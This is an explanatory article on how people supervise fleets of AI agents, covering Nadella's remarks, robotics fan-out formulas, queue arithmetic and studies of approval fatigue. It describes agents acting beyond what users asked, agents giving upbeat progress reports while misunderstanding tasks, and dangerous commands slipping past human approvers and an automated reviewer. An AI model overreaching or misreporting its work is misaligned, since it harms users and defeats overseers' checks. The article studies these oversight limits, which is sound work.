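# Human oversight of many AI agents: approval queues, exceptions and limited attention

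## Nadella's new inbox and the work of supervising many agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a company database. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after giving an answer, an agent keeps working, sometimes for hours, and may edit files, send messages or spend money along the way. Many agents also stop now and then to ask for permission, report a problem or hand back work for checking. The supervisor is the person who responds to the agents and can correct or stop them. A fleet is all the agents that one supervisor or team of supervisors is responsible for at a time.

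Starting another agent takes about a minute, but being responsible for its work takes attention, and a supervisor has no more attention to give fifty agents than one. Engineers had the same problem with robots long before there were AI agents to supervise. The problem is now easier to run into, because an office worker with no training in supervision can start many agents in a morning.

### An inbox for agents

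Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave an early description of supervising many agents. In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked him what running a big company would be like as AI agents got smarter. Nadella began by saying that Microsoft relies on email and that he comes in each morning to a full inbox. He was looking forward to agents that would write the drafts, so that he could start by reviewing and sending them. He already had at least ten agents in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and used different ones for different tasks.

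Nadella expected that working with "millions of agents" would require a new inbox where they could raise exceptions, send notifications and ask for instructions. He wanted "a smarter thing than a chat interface" to handle all this, and called it the agent manager. A chat window holds one conversation in chronological order, so someone with a hundred agents would have to open a hundred windows and read back through each one to find out whether anything was urgent.

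Nadella seems to have noticed that using agents to clear a full inbox creates a second inbox. Later in the interview, Patel asked whether AI would one day automate all cognitive labour, meaning anything a person can do at a computer. Nadella replied that cognitive labour keeps changing. If he has an inbox for managing all his agents, he asked, "is that new cognitive labor?" He did not answer directly, but he seemed to mean yes. Many agents might take over knowledge work, but a knowledge worker would still have to deal with them. An agent could sort his email, for example, and he would have the higher-level job of looking at the three drafts that needed him. Patel asked whether AI would eventually do that second job too, and Nadella said it might, but then there would be a third. Patel brought up horses, which still have uses but are no longer employed by the million.

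That exchange is about which jobs will be left for people. Whether a person can do the remaining job well is a separate question, and the three drafts show why it is hard. A person or a piece of software has decided that the other drafts can go out without Nadella. That decision follows an escalation rule, which determines which actions or cases go to a person and which go ahead without one. If the rule is bad, Nadella won't discover this by reading his three drafts carefully.

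Nadella also compared agents to documents. If someone had told him in the late 1980s that he would have a million documents on his desk, he would have pictured a million sheets of paper. Now everybody has a million documents and copes, and he said the same would happen with agents. I think most people would find this reassuring at first, but unlike a spreadsheet in a folder, an agent acts before its owner turns to it and may need an answer before it can continue.

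In February 2025, Nadella used "agent manager" to mean a piece of software. Later that year, at Microsoft's Build conference, *The State of AI with Rowan Cheung* (Cheung, 2025) used the phrase for a person's job, advertising an interview with him as "Why your next job might be AI agent manager". Both meanings are still in use. To avoid confusion, "supervisor" here always means a person.

### What the agents send

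Nadella's list mixes messages that require different things of the reader. Suppose a finance clerk supervises four agents that pay suppliers' invoices. At 9 a.m. the first agent reports that it paid 140 invoices overnight, all matched to orders. This is a notification, which needs no answer, and the agent has already continued with other work.

The second agent has a £60,000 invoice ready to pay, but the firm does not let agents pay more than £50,000 on their own, so the agent sends an approval request and does not pay until the clerk agrees. The third agent has a repair bill and cannot tell whether the Leeds office or the Hull office should bear it. It asks the clerk a question and will finish the job itself once it has the answer. The fourth has an invoice from a familiar supplier that lists an unfamiliar bank account. Its instructions do not cover the case, so it hands the whole matter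 over to the clerk as an exception. Approval requests, questions and exceptions all need an answer, and "request" is the general word for all three.

The clerk's workload depends a good deal on the mix of messages in the inbox, which a simple count would not show. The question takes ten seconds to answer for anyone who knows which roof was leaking. The approval takes one click, but it is only useful if the clerk has first looked at the order and the contract. The exception takes longest because the clerk has to work out the case from the beginning, find an old telephone number for the supplier and ring to ask whether the new account is genuine.

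If the fourth agent had overlooked the new bank account, the same invoice would have reached the clerk as one of 141 in a reassuring overnight notification. The inbox holds only problems that an agent or a rule has flagged, so an empty inbox may mean that nothing went wrong or that no agent noticed the problem.

The list Nadella gave Patel includes only exceptions, notifications and requests for instructions, not approval requests. Yet the email drafts he started from are approval requests, because the agent writes them and nothing goes out until he reads and sends it. He had two different ways of overseeing agents in mind and moved between them without saying so.

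### Approving beforehand, or watching and stepping in

An agent that needs prior approval proposes an action and waits. Under the other arrangement, the agent acts while the supervisor follows along and steps in when something looks wrong. If the supervisor goes to lunch, the first agent has to stop, while the second keeps working and its mistakes go uncorrected.

The two also use attention differently. Approvals take more attention as the agents propose more actions, and a supervisor with a long queue is under pressure to approve requests without checking them properly, since each unanswered request leaves an agent idle. Watching creates no such queue, but the supervisor must notice a problem unprompted, and in time, among many agents that are doing nothing wrong. A clerk who spots the strange bank account an hour after the payment can only try to get the money back.

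Programming has already moved a long way from the first arrangement towards the second. Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026) records Nadella's account of the steps, given at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. AI tools first completed a programmer's next line of code, then answered questions in a chat, then took on small tasks. Now a programmer can hand an agent an entire project and let it work around the clock, although Nadella conceded that agents still had some way to go before they stayed coherent for that long. Programmers who accept or reject each suggested line approve everything beforehand, in tiny pieces, and they give up that prior approval when they hand over a whole project. Nadella said that the developer still has "a lot of agency", which is fair up to a point, but the developer now exercises it by setting the task, looking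 in while the agent works and checking what comes back.

Eight days later he had a phrase for it, telling investors on an earnings call that they were entering an age of "macro delegation and micro steering" (Microsoft, 2026). His prepared remarks don't define the phrase, but it probably means that a person hands over a large piece of work and then makes small corrections while the agent does it. This sounds pleasant with one agent, but with many, delegating and steering interfere with each other, because every delegated job needs its own small corrections and only someone who has kept up with an agent can correct it sensibly.

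A third safeguard is to limit what the agent can do, which needs little of the supervisor's attention once the limits are in place. In 2025 Patel asked Nadella what minimum assurance he would want before an agent capable of weeks of work operated freely in a large company. Nadella's answer included a guarantee that the agent would stay inside its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Patel objected that models with web search were already outside the sandbox. Nadella replied that one could still control what an agent did with the results, especially where any code it wrote would run. He also wanted engineers to monitor agents much as they monitor ordinary software for attacks and faults.

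Limits of this kind help a lot, but they don't prevent mistakes within the job itself. The clerk's agents must be able to pay invoices to be useful, and a sandbox that lets them pay a supplier will also let them pay a fraudster who sends a convincing invoice. Somebody still has to judge the actions that the limits allow.

### A hundred sessions

In June 2026, Nadella described this load from his own experience. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026), a podcast that followed his keynote at that year's Build, he said that his "hundred agent sessions" passed so much cognitive load back to him that he needed a new interface. He had found it "impossible" to work with them through chat alone. He appeared on Reid Hoffman's *Possible* podcast the same month, and according to a press report, *Satya Nadella Says AI Agents Should Be Treated Like Human Employees* (2026), he often runs 100 coding agents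 at once and said "the cognitive load on me managing this is so high".

The figure of a hundred deserves only limited weight. In the press report, the hundred agents are the reporter's paraphrase. In the Latent Space conversation, the hundred sessions come up while Nadella is explaining why Microsoft had to rebuild its programming tools, and he may be describing a typical user's work rather than his own. He also has a commercial interest. On the January call, he described the new ways of deploying, managing and protecting agents that customers would need as a "significant growth opportunity" for Microsoft, which had just introduced Agent 365, a product for extending a company's existing controls to its agents. None of this makes his complaint insincere, but it is one busy man's impression and not a measurement of what a person can supervise.

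In June Nadella also told Latent Space that within six months people would wake up to find that agents had worked through the night on their behalf, with their delegated authority and even under their identity. They would then need a tool to see what the agents had done, and he imagined himself asking, "Did I do this work?" He told Hoffman the same month that agents need identities, sandboxes and policies to govern them. Separate identities would at least let a company's records distinguish the agent's actions from the person's, but they would not settle who is responsible. On that question, Nadella had told Patel in 2025 that no society would let a human get away with saying "AI did that". Together, these remarks imply that supervisors would be responsible for overnight work that no person saw.

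Nadella's most concrete example is the team that runs the network for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The team deals with more than 500 fibre operators, and when a cable is cut, someone has to answer the emails and arrange the repair. Microsoft had added more Azure capacity in 15 months than in Azure's first 15 years, and the team concluded that it could not keep working the old way. It redefined its job as building a system of agents, called Miles, that does the networking. Where it would once have asked for more staff, it asked for more tokens, the units in which companies measure and pay for AI use. Nadella calls this "meta work", and it is a good example of people moving from doing a job to supervising it. However, he doesn't say how many of the emails Miles hands back to a person, or how often it sends a repair crew to the wrong place.

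In October 2026, Nadella shifted his emphasis to containment. NDTV Profit reported a blog post in which he wrote, "We must build systems whose actions we can contain", and called for tools that trace an AI system's behaviour to specific code paths and for timely disclosure when systems fail. He had already asked for sandboxes and monitoring in 2025. Containment limits the damage when a supervisor misses something, and tracing helps explain the miss afterwards, but neither helps the supervisor work through the exceptions waiting for review.

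Few published figures show how many agents other people supervise, because most count something else. On its January 2026 call, Microsoft said that over 80% of the Fortune 500 had active agents built with its low-code tools, which require little or no programming. That figure would count a company with only one agent. Microsoft also said that Purview, its compliance software, had audited 24 billion Copilot interactions in the quarter, nine times as many as a year earlier, but this is a count of interactions across all customers, not of agents. Even a count of the agents running at one company would not show how many each person supervises, since ten thousand agents could be divided evenly among five thousand employees or all supervised by a team of six.

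In the Latent Space conversation, Nadella did not say how often the hundred sessions stop for him, how long he spends on each request or how often he answers one wrongly. We can infer very little about a supervisor's workload from the number of agents without knowing how often they stop. If a hundred agents each raise one exception a day, they produce a hundred cases, which may take a clerk a full day or more. If each raises one every ten minutes, the clerk gets ten cases a minute and can still click on each of them, but has no time to read the invoice, let alone ring the supplier.

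## Estimating how many agents one person can supervise

A supervisor's workload depends on the number of agents, how long each agent can run before it needs a person, and how long the person then has to spend on it. Robotics researchers were working with the last two figures twenty years ago. They call the number of robots one person can operate at once the fan-out, and their formula for it applies to AI agents with a few changes.

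### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagined a simple robot crossing ground scattered with rocks and trees. Its operator points it in the right direction and turns to something else. The robot does well for a while, then drifts off course or runs into a tree, so on average its performance drops the longer the operator ignores it. Neglect time is how long the operator can leave the robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it performing well again.

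Each robot repeats this cycle, so it takes up a fixed share of its operator's time, namely the interaction time divided by the length of the whole cycle. Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into one person:

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time

A robot that needs one minute of attention and then runs unattended for nine takes a tenth of its operator's time, so one person can operate ten of them, a fan-out of ten. A car has a fan-out of about one because it has almost no neglect time, which is the time it can run unattended.

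This number can rise without any more work getting done. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next tree, so its neglect time goes up while its usefulness goes down. They also describe a robot that takes its orders in formal logic and then runs for a long time unaided, but whose operator takes so long to compose the orders that the gain disappears. Something similar can happen with a coding agent that runs all afternoon on a specification that took all morning to write. The time spent writing the specification is part of the interaction time, but people who count only the agent's interruptions will leave it out.

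A year or so of experiments showed that neglect time was awkward to measure. In 2004 Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, described how they had put simulated robots down at random places, given them random goals and timed how long they ran before getting stuck. The resulting predictions of fan-out were much too high. When the researchers went back to the videotapes, they saw people turning robots round well before a dead end, setting them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with long ones, and watching robots that were running perfectly well. Olsen and Wood therefore measured activity time instead, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command:

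fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

If a robot keeps working while its operator deals with it, activity time equals interaction time plus neglect time, and the two formulas agree. If the robot stands still during the interaction, the second formula gives exactly one robot fewer than the first, because it leaves out the robot being attended to. This second case also applies to an AI agent that stops for approval.

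### What people managed in experiments

Olsen and Wood tested the formula on people steering simulated robots through mazes. They first paid students for their time, but some sat out the session and still collected the money. The researchers then switched to races with cash prizes, with eight people in a room, and fan-out went up. Each person had 18 robots available, far more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number moving.

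People kept 1.46 robots going when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.11 when the robots could plan a path around nearby obstacles. With path-planning robots and fewer obstacles in the maze, the figure rose to 9.09. The fastest of the simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, meaning that people could not keep even one busy all the time. A smaller screen, which made people scroll around the maze, cut the figure for the path-planning robots from 5.11 to 3.97. The people and controls were similar throughout, so an estimate of how many robots one person can supervise means little unless it specifies the robots, their task and the screen.

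Olsen and Wood could not time interactions directly, because most of an interaction happens in the operator's head. They instead calculated interaction time by dividing activity time by fan-out, then checked whether the result stayed the same for different robots with the same controls. It mostly did, except when fan-out was very low, where people stopped planning and spent nearly all their effort on a single robot.

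Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, looked for the point at which adding another robot stops helping. Twelve people, mostly students, each ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in a maze. A robot had to reach an object, wait while its operator found a given city on a US map (a stand-in for examining sensor data), and carry the object out. After eight minutes the maze blew up, destroying anything still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

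The number of objects brought out rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. Robot losses were much higher with six robots than with four, partly because people misjudged how long it would take to get all the robots out. The best team size was therefore between four and six, and Crandall and Cummings note that the exact number depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. If robots are expensive, four is better, even though six bring out more objects. A firm faces the same tradeoff if adding agents means it processes more invoices but also pays a few more fraudulent ones.

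The experiment also shows that extrapolating from a trial with two agents can give a wrong estimate for a larger team. Average interaction time hardly changed with team size, differing by only 2.34 seconds between two robots and eight. But neglect time was much longer with eight robots, so a measurement from two would have been far too short. People with two robots rerouted them whenever they seemed to wander, while people with eight left them alone until they arrived. The larger teams also went deeper into the maze, which took longer. People with more robots were also less likely to choose the right one to attend to.

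Reviews of the robotics literature give a wide range of ratios. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, gives a range from two or three operators for a single robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots, with the higher figures depending on how much the robots do for themselves. *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, an American government report, gives a limit of 16 craft when the operator only picks destinations, seven when the piloting or the mission is moderately complex, and four when the craft are complex and differ from one another. An office worker whose agents are all doing different jobs is closer to the four-craft case than to the 16-craft case.

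### Corrections for switching, waiting and distrust

The original formula treats an interaction as a single block of time. Olsen and Wood split it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, deciding what it should do next, and giving the command. The first two steps get harder as the fleet grows. According to Whetten and colleagues, Goodrich and others later extended the model to account for switching between robots and for different kinds of robots.

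Someone supervising AI agents may well spend longer switching between projects than answering requests. Suppose an agent asks whether it may delete an old database table. Typing "yes" takes a second, but the supervisor first has to remember which project this is and why the table exists. Even if answering takes 90 seconds and getting back into the project takes only 30, each request takes two minutes, and one person can handle a quarter fewer agents than if switching took no time.

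Cummings and colleagues made a different correction, for the time a robot spends waiting because its operator is busy or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Crandall and Cummings give it in this form:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

One study compared four ways of predicting fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, with the four to six robots that had worked best in its maze task. The uncorrected formula predicted a higher fan-out when people had been running more robots during the measurements, and it was right only with measurements from teams of six or eight. The formula corrected for waiting time gave much steadier predictions, but they were too low, probably because it adds each robot's waiting time to the interaction time as if it all took up the operator's time, even though several robots can wait during the same minute. The corrected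 formula is still useful to someone who cares about robots standing idle, but it doesn't measure how busy the operator is.

The latest revision, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), concerns trust. It argues that neglect time confuses how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's real ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the further the operator's estimate is from that ability, the further actual fan-out falls below the limit. As the researchers had predicted, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out in their experiment, and the new model did better.

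This explains what Olsen and Wood saw on their videotapes, and it applies to AI agents with little change. Suppose an agent can work reliably for half an hour. A nervous supervisor who checks every ten minutes interacts with it three times when once would be enough. An overconfident supervisor who returns after two hours saves some attention but may find an hour and a half of work built on a mistake. The nervous supervisor will not benefit from better agents without some reason to believe the agents are better.

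### Twenty agents and a queue

Suppose each agent asks for something twice an hour, and each answer takes 90 seconds, including the time to remember what the agent is doing. One agent uses three minutes of every hour, or 5% of the supervisor's time, so twenty agents use all of it. The fan-out formula gives the same limit, since a 30-minute cycle divided by a 90-second interaction is 20.

Utilisation is the share of the supervisor's time spent answering requests. At 20 agents it is 100%, which works only if each request arrives just as the supervisor finishes the last. Real requests bunch up. Three may come in the same minute, followed by ten minutes with none, and the supervisor cannot use those idle minutes to answer requests that have not arrived yet.

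The simplest model of this is what queueing theorists call the M/M/1 queue. It has one server, requests that arrive at random and independently of one another, and answers whose lengths vary at random around an average. The mean time from request to answer, including the answering itself, is

mean time = average answer time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

At 14 agents utilisation is 70%, and the mean time is 90 seconds divided by 0.3, or five minutes. It triples to 15 minutes at 18 agents, then doubles to 30 at 19. A supervisor who has coped with ten agents and adds more one at a time gets little warning of this, because the early additions add almost no delay.

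The model treats the rate at which agents send requests as constant, however many are unanswered. That is roughly right for agents that work on another part of the job while they wait, but wrong for agents that stop, because a stopped agent can't send another request. With 19 agents, the M/M/1 queue contains 19 unanswered requests on average. If each agent stopped until its request was answered, that would mean all 19 were stopped and no new requests were arriving.

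For agents that stop to wait for an answer, the better model is the one engineers devised for a mechanic looking after a room of machines that break down. Suppose each agent works for an average of 30 minutes after one answer before it needs the next. The table compares the two cases.

| Agents | Mean time to an answer if agents keep working | Mean time to an answer if agents stop | Agents stopped at any moment, on average |
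|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 1.4 |
| 18 | 15 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 2.4 |
| 19 | 30 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 2.8 |
| 20 | grows without limit | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 |
| 30 | grows without limit | 15.4 minutes | 10.2 |

The waits are shorter when agents stop, but only because the fleet slows down to the supervisor's pace. The supervisor can give at most 40 answers an hour, and each answer starts half an hour of work, so no more than 20 agents can be working on average, whatever the fleet's size. With 30 agents, about ten are idle at any moment and fewer than 20 are working. Starting another ten would leave 20 idle and 20 working.

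This is much safer than an unlimited backlog, but ten idle agents on the screen add to the pressure on the supervisor to approve without checking. Letting agents keep working while they wait for a decision removes that pressure, but some will base work on a guess that the supervisor later rejects.

The most effective way to raise the ceiling is to have the agents ask less often. If each agent asks a tenth as often, once every five hours, it uses 0.5% of the supervisor's time and the ceiling rises from 20 agents to 200. The wait then reaches five minutes at 140 agents instead of 14. By this arithmetic, Nadella's hundred agents would take about as much of his time as those 14 if each asked him once every three and a half hours.

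In practice the gain will usually be smaller than tenfold, because the easy requests are eliminated first. Suppose nine requests in ten were routine and the remaining one takes six minutes, because it involves reading a contract or calling a supplier. Each agent then uses 2% of the supervisor's time, and the ceiling is 50 agents instead of 200. That is still a large improvement over 20, but anyone who had hired one supervisor for 200 agents would need three more.

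### How much of the day to leave free

Human-factors engineers often quote 70% utilisation as the point beyond which a supervisor's performance begins to fall. The figure is best treated as a rule of thumb, because the queue calculation has no such threshold. Delays grow at an increasing rate as utilisation rises, and how much delay is tolerable depends on the work. A five-minute wait hardly matters when an agent is tidying a spreadsheet, but it is far too long if the agent has noticed a payment going to the wrong account.

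The figure is also hard to apply. Olsen and Wood's interaction time includes the time a supervisor spends looking over the fleet and deciding what to open next. Software can record how long a request stays open on the screen, but it cannot easily record this other time. A supervisor whose log shows 70% may therefore have no free time.

Whetten and colleagues offer some evidence that operators benefit from spare capacity. They had 48 people, working alone or in pairs, search simulated buildings for bombs and, in some sessions, the surrounding ground for mines as well. With six bomb-searching robots available, people working alone kept 3.47 in use on average, while people in pairs kept 2.19 each. The number of bombs found per person did not differ significantly, but the groups were small enough that a real difference could have gone undetected. In the harder sessions with mines, members of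 pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported less time pressure. Members of pairs also found fewer mines each, which Whetten and colleagues attribute to the easy mines running out. They concluded from a separate computer simulation that operators may get more done when they work below their maximum capacity.

Sharing a fleet between supervisors also helps with bunched requests. In the example above, two people with 18 agents each would take 15 minutes on average to answer a request. If they pooled the 36 agents and whoever was free took the next request, the average would fall to about eight minutes, provided each could answer any agent's request equally quickly. In *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (2012), Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli compared split and shared fleets using 24 pairs of people, each pair searching a simulated disaster site with 24 robots.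 Some pairs split the robots 12 and 12, and others shared them all.

Pairs that shared their robots found about as many victims as pairs that split them, but reported a lower workload. The difference was clearest for the more heavily loaded member of each pair. Gao and colleagues suggest that the stronger searcher was covering for the weaker one, and that people with their own 12 robots felt pressure from having nobody to back them up. Sharing is probably harder with AI agents, because a colleague who takes over a request about an unfamiliar contract has to read the contract.

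### One commander and a hundred robots

One field study seems to contradict these modest numbers. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Their data came from OFFSET, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme in which teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns on army training sites. At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the swarms included up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots, plus as many as 100 simulated vehicles.

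One commander at a time ran the swarm from indoors, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The robots looked for coded markers that represented clues, civilians, enemies and explosives. Some markers could disable a robot that came near. Shifts lasted 1 to 3.5 hours.

The team estimated the commander's workload using a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone that recorded speech, and a meter that measured background noise. Software used these readings to estimate mental, physical, speech and listening load separately. Every five seconds, it combined these estimates with a figure for visual load into an overall score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

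Across 12 recorded shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores reached that level, or about 3%. Overload came in bursts. On the day distinguished visitors came to watch, the commander had to get every vehicle into the air or on the road at once and keep them moving, and 16% of the scores in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest unbroken spell of overload that day lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries.

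The percentage is less reliable than it looks. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped build the system and had worked on the project since 2017. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual load was an average taken from a model of another task. The noise meter kept failing, and the team filled the gaps with plausible values. Stress also raises heart and breathing rates, which probably inflated some of the scores on the visitors' day. During the busiest period that day, the commander rated the workload well below the software's scores but rated the stress as very high.

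Still, the commanders got the swarm through its missions, often in bad conditions, and they seldom dealt with single robots. A commander would choose a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, and the software would pick suitable vehicles nearby and send them. The vehicles planned their own routes and tried to free themselves when stuck. Drones with low batteries flew home automatically. Much of the work went into a plan written before the shift, so eight tactics were enough to launch the opening wave on the visitors' day. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams says of driving every vehicle separately that "a single human can't do that", and compares the commander to a quarterback calling a play.

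In terms of the formula, the commander was supervising a handful of groups, each with a long neglect time. Workload tended to rise when the commander had to deal with individual vehicles, for example to free some that were blocking one another or to choose particular ones for a job. One person gave the swarm its orders, but the operation needed many others to change the batteries, watch for accidents and run the computer that passed the orders to the robots.

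In office work, too, one instruction can sometimes direct many agents. A finance clerk with 50 agents paying invoices could tell them all to hold any invoice with a changed bank account, instead of instructing each agent separately. The clerk could not do this if the agents were working on 50 different projects, because no single instruction would make sense for all of them. A hundred agents doing the same job may therefore be easier to supervise than ten doing different jobs, so any claim about how many agents one person can supervise should describe how similar the agents' tasks are.

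### What users of coding agents report

Programmers who run several coding agents at once say they can keep up with far fewer than a hundred. Their figures include about four, "low single digits", seven, and five to twenty. These are self-reports with the same gaps as Nadella's, and people who write about their agents are probably keener on them than most.

Even so, the figures are compatible. If each answer takes 90 seconds and the programmer wants to spend 70% of their time answering, they can handle 28 requests an hour. Four agents would reach that limit if each asked seven times an hour, and 20 agents would reach it if each asked about once every 43 minutes. A programmer who approves every command and one who reads only the final result could easily differ this much in how many agents they can supervise, without either being better at it.

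It is also somewhat unclear what people are counting. Whetten and colleagues gave people six robots and found fewer than four in use. Someone with 20 agents open on a screen may likewise have five working, ten waiting and five forgotten. A fair count would include only agents that are making progress and have had their last request answered.

Controlled experiments on people supervising several language-model agents are hard to find. The evidence comes from studies of people supervising robots, most of them simulated, and it probably makes supervision look easier than it will be with agents. A supervisor can see on a map that a robot is stuck behind a tree, but may have to read some of an agent's work to discover that it has misunderstood its task, because the agent may go on producing tidy work and positive progress reports. This increases interaction time and makes the supervisor's estimate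 of how long to leave the agent alone less reliable.

A person setting up a fleet can get a usable first estimate from a week of records. The records should show how often each agent makes a request, how long it takes to handle a request, from opening it to resuming other work, and how many agents are stopped at a typical moment. As Crandall and Cummings's experiment suggests, the records should come from a fleet close to the planned size, and the estimate will need redoing when the agents or the tasks change.

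None of the formulas includes whether the supervisor's answers are right. They count an answer as complete when the agent can resume work, so accuracy under load has to be measured separately. Suppose the supervisor with 20 agents stops reading the requests and approves each one in five seconds. Each agent now takes ten seconds of the supervisor's time an hour, and the fan-out formula gives a new ceiling of 360 agents.

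## Measuring how well people judge when requests pile up

A log can show how many requests a supervisor approved and how quickly, but not how many they should have refused. The direct way to find out is to show people a plainly bad request and count how many stop it. The few experiments that have done this with AI agents suggest that people let through a large share of bad requests, and in the largest they let through most of them.

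### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 people. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in manual mode it asks the programmer for permission before it acts. The company hired paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

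The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a separate model allows or blocks each action in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers blocked.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. By subtraction from those counts, the tester and the automated reviewer blocked the same 137 commands, and 110 got past both. Putting the testers behind the automated reviewer would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, so a firm can't assume that a person will catch whatever the software misses. This estimate is probably pessimistic, because real second reviewers would see far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully.

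The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without checking after many similar requests. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. People who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than people who read, so the late group may have contained more of them from the start. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command.

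Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. About 83 of every 100 testers who saw the command early, after few other prompts, approved it, compared with about 95 of every 100 who saw it late. If the two groups were otherwise alike, fatigue accounts for about 12 of those 95 approvals and something else accounts for the other 83.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. The company acknowledges that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the figure as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect supervisor approves 99.9% of requests, and people who approve 97% refuse 30 times as many as they need to. Their refusals may still miss the harmful request, which can't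 be determined from the approval rate.

How people avoid the prompts is more revealing. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they don't agree to everything.

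*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the agent had permission to act without asking, which some users allow because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Another category, with 31 reports, covers prompts that told the user too little. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Reports of damage can't show how often prompts prevented it, but they show that a person can read a prompt attentively and still not know what approving it will do.

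Repeated approval is therefore hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. A tool that gave its agent more freedom after a long run of approvals could be responding only to the supervisor's fatigue.

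### Reasons to doubt the size of the gap

Anthropic sells both the agent and the automated reviewer, and it published these results a week before auto mode became the default on several of its plans. It doesn't list the dangerous commands or say how many harmless ones the testers or the reviewer would have stopped. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100% on this test. Auto mode almost certainly didn't block everything, since *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has separately put its false-alarm rate on real traffic at 0.4%.

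The testers were also working on somebody else's project, where a mistake had no consequences for them. Programmers whose own files are at risk have more reason to read the commands, and they know which folders matter. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Programmers at work also have deadlines, and they see a clearly dangerous command far less than once a session. Some of these differences would make programmers more careful than the testers and others less careful, so 13.6% is not a reliable estimate for other workplaces.

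The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from consenting accounts, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users choose their own mode. If people switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions will contain more harm however well they check.

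The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted the main conclusion, calling confirmation fatigue real and auto mode better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode. He wanted more independent confirmation, mainly of the company's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

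Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which seems odd given this result. The advice makes more sense if people examine a single important change more carefully than their sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, but the experiment didn't test that.

Programmers describe their own habits more favourably. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 people, found that experienced developers planned and supervised actively and used agents on only a few tasks at a time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the experiment, since a developer can approve prompts with little scrutiny and then check the code. But they are mostly self-reported,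 and the testers in the experiment might well have described themselves the same way.

### Two smaller experiments

No independent group appears to have repeated the 1,053-person test, but two have measured something similar. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, a trip to the airport and the evening after it. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions, which were described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

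This group blocked 59.6% of the seven. 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would find helpful. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these "misses" are therefore differences of opinion about what an assistant should do. People spent an average of about eight seconds on each request. Yan preregistered the main analyses and had no funding from an employer or institution.

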